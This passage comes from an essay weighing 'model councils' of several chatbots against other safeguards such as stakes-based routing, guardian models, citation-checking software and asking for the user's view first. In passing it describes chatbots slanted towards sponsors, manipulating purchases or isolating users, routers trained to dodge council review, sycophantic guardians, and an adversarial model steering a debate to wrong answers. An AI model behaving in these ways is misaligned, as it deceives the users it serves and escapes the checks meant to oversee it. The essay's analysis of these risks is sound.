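Companies can pay to reduce the delay. Anthropic sells a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as quick for twice the price, which could cut a council's response time from 30 seconds to 12. Prices may also fall, as they did with Fable 5.2, which costs a fifth less than the previous version. But lower prices also make it cheaper to give a single model more time to think, so they don't by themselves favour councils.

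### Why would a company consult its rivals?

If OpenAI made a council the default in ChatGPT, it would be paying Anthropic and Google for answers that show its users how good competing models are. It would also reveal to those companies what its users ask about, and depend on them even though they could raise their prices or cut off access.

Companies that already resell other firms' models have less to lose, and the two best-known councils come from Perplexity and Microsoft. A search engine, browser or phone maker could offer one too, since it would have to buy at least some of the models anyway. Large customers could also insist on a council. For example, a government buying a chatbot for its schools could require a second company's model to review answers about health.

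A company with its own models would find it easier to build a council from only those models. Judging by Kohli's measurements, this would do little extra damage to accuracy. But if the company had slanted its models towards a sponsor or a political party, all the members could share the slant. Companies therefore have the most reason to adopt the version that would protect users least from the companies.

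### Who would see the question?

A default council would send whole conversations to several firms, including what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If each firm had a 1% chance of a serious data leak in a given year, independently of the others, using four firms would raise the chance of at least one leak to 3.9%. The 1% is invented, but adding firms raises the risk whatever the true figure is.

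The terms of service determine what the firms may do with users' questions. Google uses what developers send through its free tier to improve its products, but not what they send through its paid tier. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for eligible customers. So a council on paid terms could stop Google from using the questions to improve its products, but several companies might still store them.

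The company running the council could send questions under its own account, so the other firms would not know who was asking. It could also remove names and addresses. Removing more than that can make the answer worse, since a model can't warn about a patient's kidney disease if the question leaves it out. Or the company could use models that anyone can download and run them on its own servers, so that no question leaves. That would also end the dependence on rivals' prices, though the council of downloadable models did somewhat worse than the other two councils in Misaghi and colleagues' eye-disease trial.

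At work, an administrator can accept these terms for everyone. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) told administrators that existing data policies still applied and that it had identified no compliance considerations. A consumer chatbot has no administrator to weigh the risk. EU data protection law would require the provider to tell users what kinds of organisation receive their data, and it gives extra protection to health information. A notice that few people read would not resolve concerns about defaults, so a cautious company might ask each user once, in plain words, before sending anything to another firm, though the council would then no longer strictly be a default.

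### Who picks the members and the chair?

The company that runs the council would normally choose its members and chair. This would give the company power over the final answer, which is also what makes the chair a weak point. The company could pick weak rivals to make its own model look good, or a chair that serves the company's commercial interests. Letting users choose would help only the few who change settings.

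An outside body could publish a list of models that meet a standard, and the system could draw members from it at random for each question. This would make it harder for a seller or propagandist to tailor material to the panel. The company could still write the instructions, so the outside body would have to inspect those too. If members read one another's answers, it would also need to test how candidates behave in a group. Toback's *Using an AI “Council” to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making* describes experiments by Kraidia and colleagues in which one persuasive, adversarial model pushed a debate towards wrong answers and made the other models more likely to agree on them.

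Competition law would matter most if the leading companies built a council together. A company that buys answers from a rival at the public price is an ordinary customer. But if four companies agreed on who could join, what each would be paid and how to share information about users, they could shut out a fifth developer and would have less reason to compete with one another. EU and US law restrict such agreements. Open membership rules and an independent operator would reduce the problem, though regulators would probably still want to see the contract. A council chosen by one dominant chatbot company could raise a different complaint, since a rival left out might lose a large share of its business.

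### Telling users about disagreement

Making the separate page of members' answers more detailed would not help, since few users would open it. In Standard Council, the analyst's notes averaged 7,150 words, 50% longer than the final answers, and hardly anyone with a question about back pain would read them. Wu and colleagues also told the writer not to mention the council or its members, so readers of the final answer would see uncertainty but not which model had objected.

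A default council should state an important disagreement in a sentence, such as "One of the four models advises against this if you take water tablets." A sensible test of importance is whether the user would act differently if the dissenting model were right. A disagreement about the dose of a medicine would pass this test, but one about the date of a treaty seldom would.

A council should show users dissenting answers because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. According to *When One Model Isn’t Enough*, an earlier version of Wu and colleagues' paper found that 41% of the council's errors came from overruling a member that had the right answer, and 19% from all the members making the same mistake. The current version omits that analysis, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. If they are roughly right, showing users the minority answer could expose more errors than adding another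 member.

### A council only when the stakes are high

Using a council for only a small share of questions would solve much of the cost problem. The rule for deciding when to check an answer gives a rough threshold for when to use one. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and a council exposes half of the mistakes. Consulting it would then save, on average, 2.5% of the money or time lost to a mistake. The nine-call council with mid-priced models costs 8 cents more than a single answer, which is worth paying if a mistake would cost more than $3.20. Waiting the extra 20 seconds is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 13 minutes.

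By this calculation, a council would be worthwhile for many ordinary questions. But the calculation assumes that users act on every warning, and it ignores the time they lose to false alarms. It also doesn't account for who pays and who benefits. The company pays the 8 cents and the user avoids the mistake, so the company would use councils less often than its users would want, unless it could charge for them or would be liable for bad advice.

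The system also has to recognise important questions. Wu and colleagues' April design looked for simple questions instead, but a simple question can be important. Its first filter marked a message as trivial if it was a greeting, or if it had at most 18 characters and at most four tokens. "Chest pain" would count as trivial under that rule, and would reach the council only if the second filter, a small language model, disagreed.

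Subject matter is a better guide, and companies already sort conversations by subject. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics. Anthropic automatically reroutes many biology and cybersecurity questions from Fable 5.2 to less capable models. This sorting makes mistakes, and Anthropic has had to adjust its biology filter because it caught too many harmless questions. A router could also look for signs that the user is about to do something hard to undo, such as sending money, stopping a medicine or resigning.

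Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions have high stakes, and a router sends 90% of them to the council but also mistakenly sends 10% of the rest. The council then handles 45 high-stakes questions and 95 others. With these invented numbers, routing would cut the average cost of the mid-priced nine-call design from 8.6 cents per question to 1.8 cents, but five high-stakes questions would still get only one model's answer.

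Routing by stakes works less well against manipulation. A chatbot that makes each purchase 50 cents more expensive would never trigger a council review, and neither would one that slowly convinces a user that their friends are at fault. A dishonest company could also train its router to treat the questions it wants to influence as unimportant. To help catch such manipulation, an auditor could later send a small random sample of all questions to a council, with users' permission. This would be fairly cheap, since OpenAI takes 40% off the price of some requests that can wait up to eight hours. The results would come too late to warn the users in the sample, but they could reveal a pattern across thousands of conversations.

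### A guardian model for each user

Another way to protect people is to give each of them a model that works only for them. Such a guardian would learn one person's values and preferences from their writing and corrections, and act as that person would if they had more time and skill. It would read incoming messages, screen out fraud and propaganda, and instruct other AI systems on their behalf.

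A guardian could catch attacks that never pass through a chatbot. It might have told the Arup employee that the colleagues on the video call were fake, or noticed that five apparently unrelated messages were pushing the same story. It could also notice changes over months, such as a user no longer seeing friends. A council that only compares answers to a question would miss all of these.

A council would catch faults in the guardian itself. The guardian would probably run on one company's model and inherit its errors and any slant. It might also be extremely sycophantic, because a model trained to share its user's outlook has no independent view from which to object. Someone developing a delusion could end up with a guardian that reinforced it. Anyone who broke into the guardian would get a detailed profile of its owner and the ability to speak for them.

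A good guardian would also need to keep learning from its user. Today's chatbots mostly do this only by storing notes, so a guardian is further from ready than a council. If it worked, the guardian could decide when its user needed a council and choose the members, which would take both decisions away from the chatbot company.

### Ordinary software that checks citations

Some checks don't need a language model. A program can look up whether a cited article exists, whether its author and date are right, whether the journal has retracted it, and whether a quotation appears in the text. The program gives the same result every time, and persuasion can't change it. Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal used ordinary code to check its quotations.

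Such software would catch an invented reference that every member of a council had accepted. It would be cheap and almost instant, and it could give the exact reason for a rejection. Besides "sound" and "false", it should have a third verdict for sources it can't open, since either of the other two would mislead people.

A real quotation can still be untrue, out of date or out of context. The software would pass a planted web page as long as the chatbot quoted it accurately, and it would pass paltering, which misleads using only true statements. It also has nothing to check when a chatbot gives personal advice without citing anything. A council might at least help in these cases, because another member may point out that the page is unreliable or mention the fact that the first one left out. Since the software costs so little, a company could run it on every answer and use the council mainly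 to assess what the sources mean.

### Asking for the user's view first

A chatbot could also ask users what they think before it answers. Someone choosing between two pensions might have to pick one and give a reason before seeing where the chatbot's answer differed. For homework, it could offer a hint instead of the solution, much like the tutoring version of Bastani and colleagues' chatbot, which largely removed the harm to students' later work.

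This is the only one of these measures aimed directly at cognitive surrender and loss of skill. A council gives people a better-checked answer but no more practice at judging answers. People who have committed to an answer are also more likely to notice when the chatbot's differs.

The method does little for someone who can only guess about pensions. They need correct information, which another model may supply. Asking for the user's view first can also make sycophancy worse, because that view reveals which answer the user would like to hear. To avoid this, the system should withhold the user's view from the model until it has written its answer.

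Annoyance may be the larger obstacle, because people asked a question before every answer could switch to a chatbot that doesn't do this. So this measure, too, would have to be limited to queries where the user's own judgement matters, and the system would have the same difficulty recognising them.
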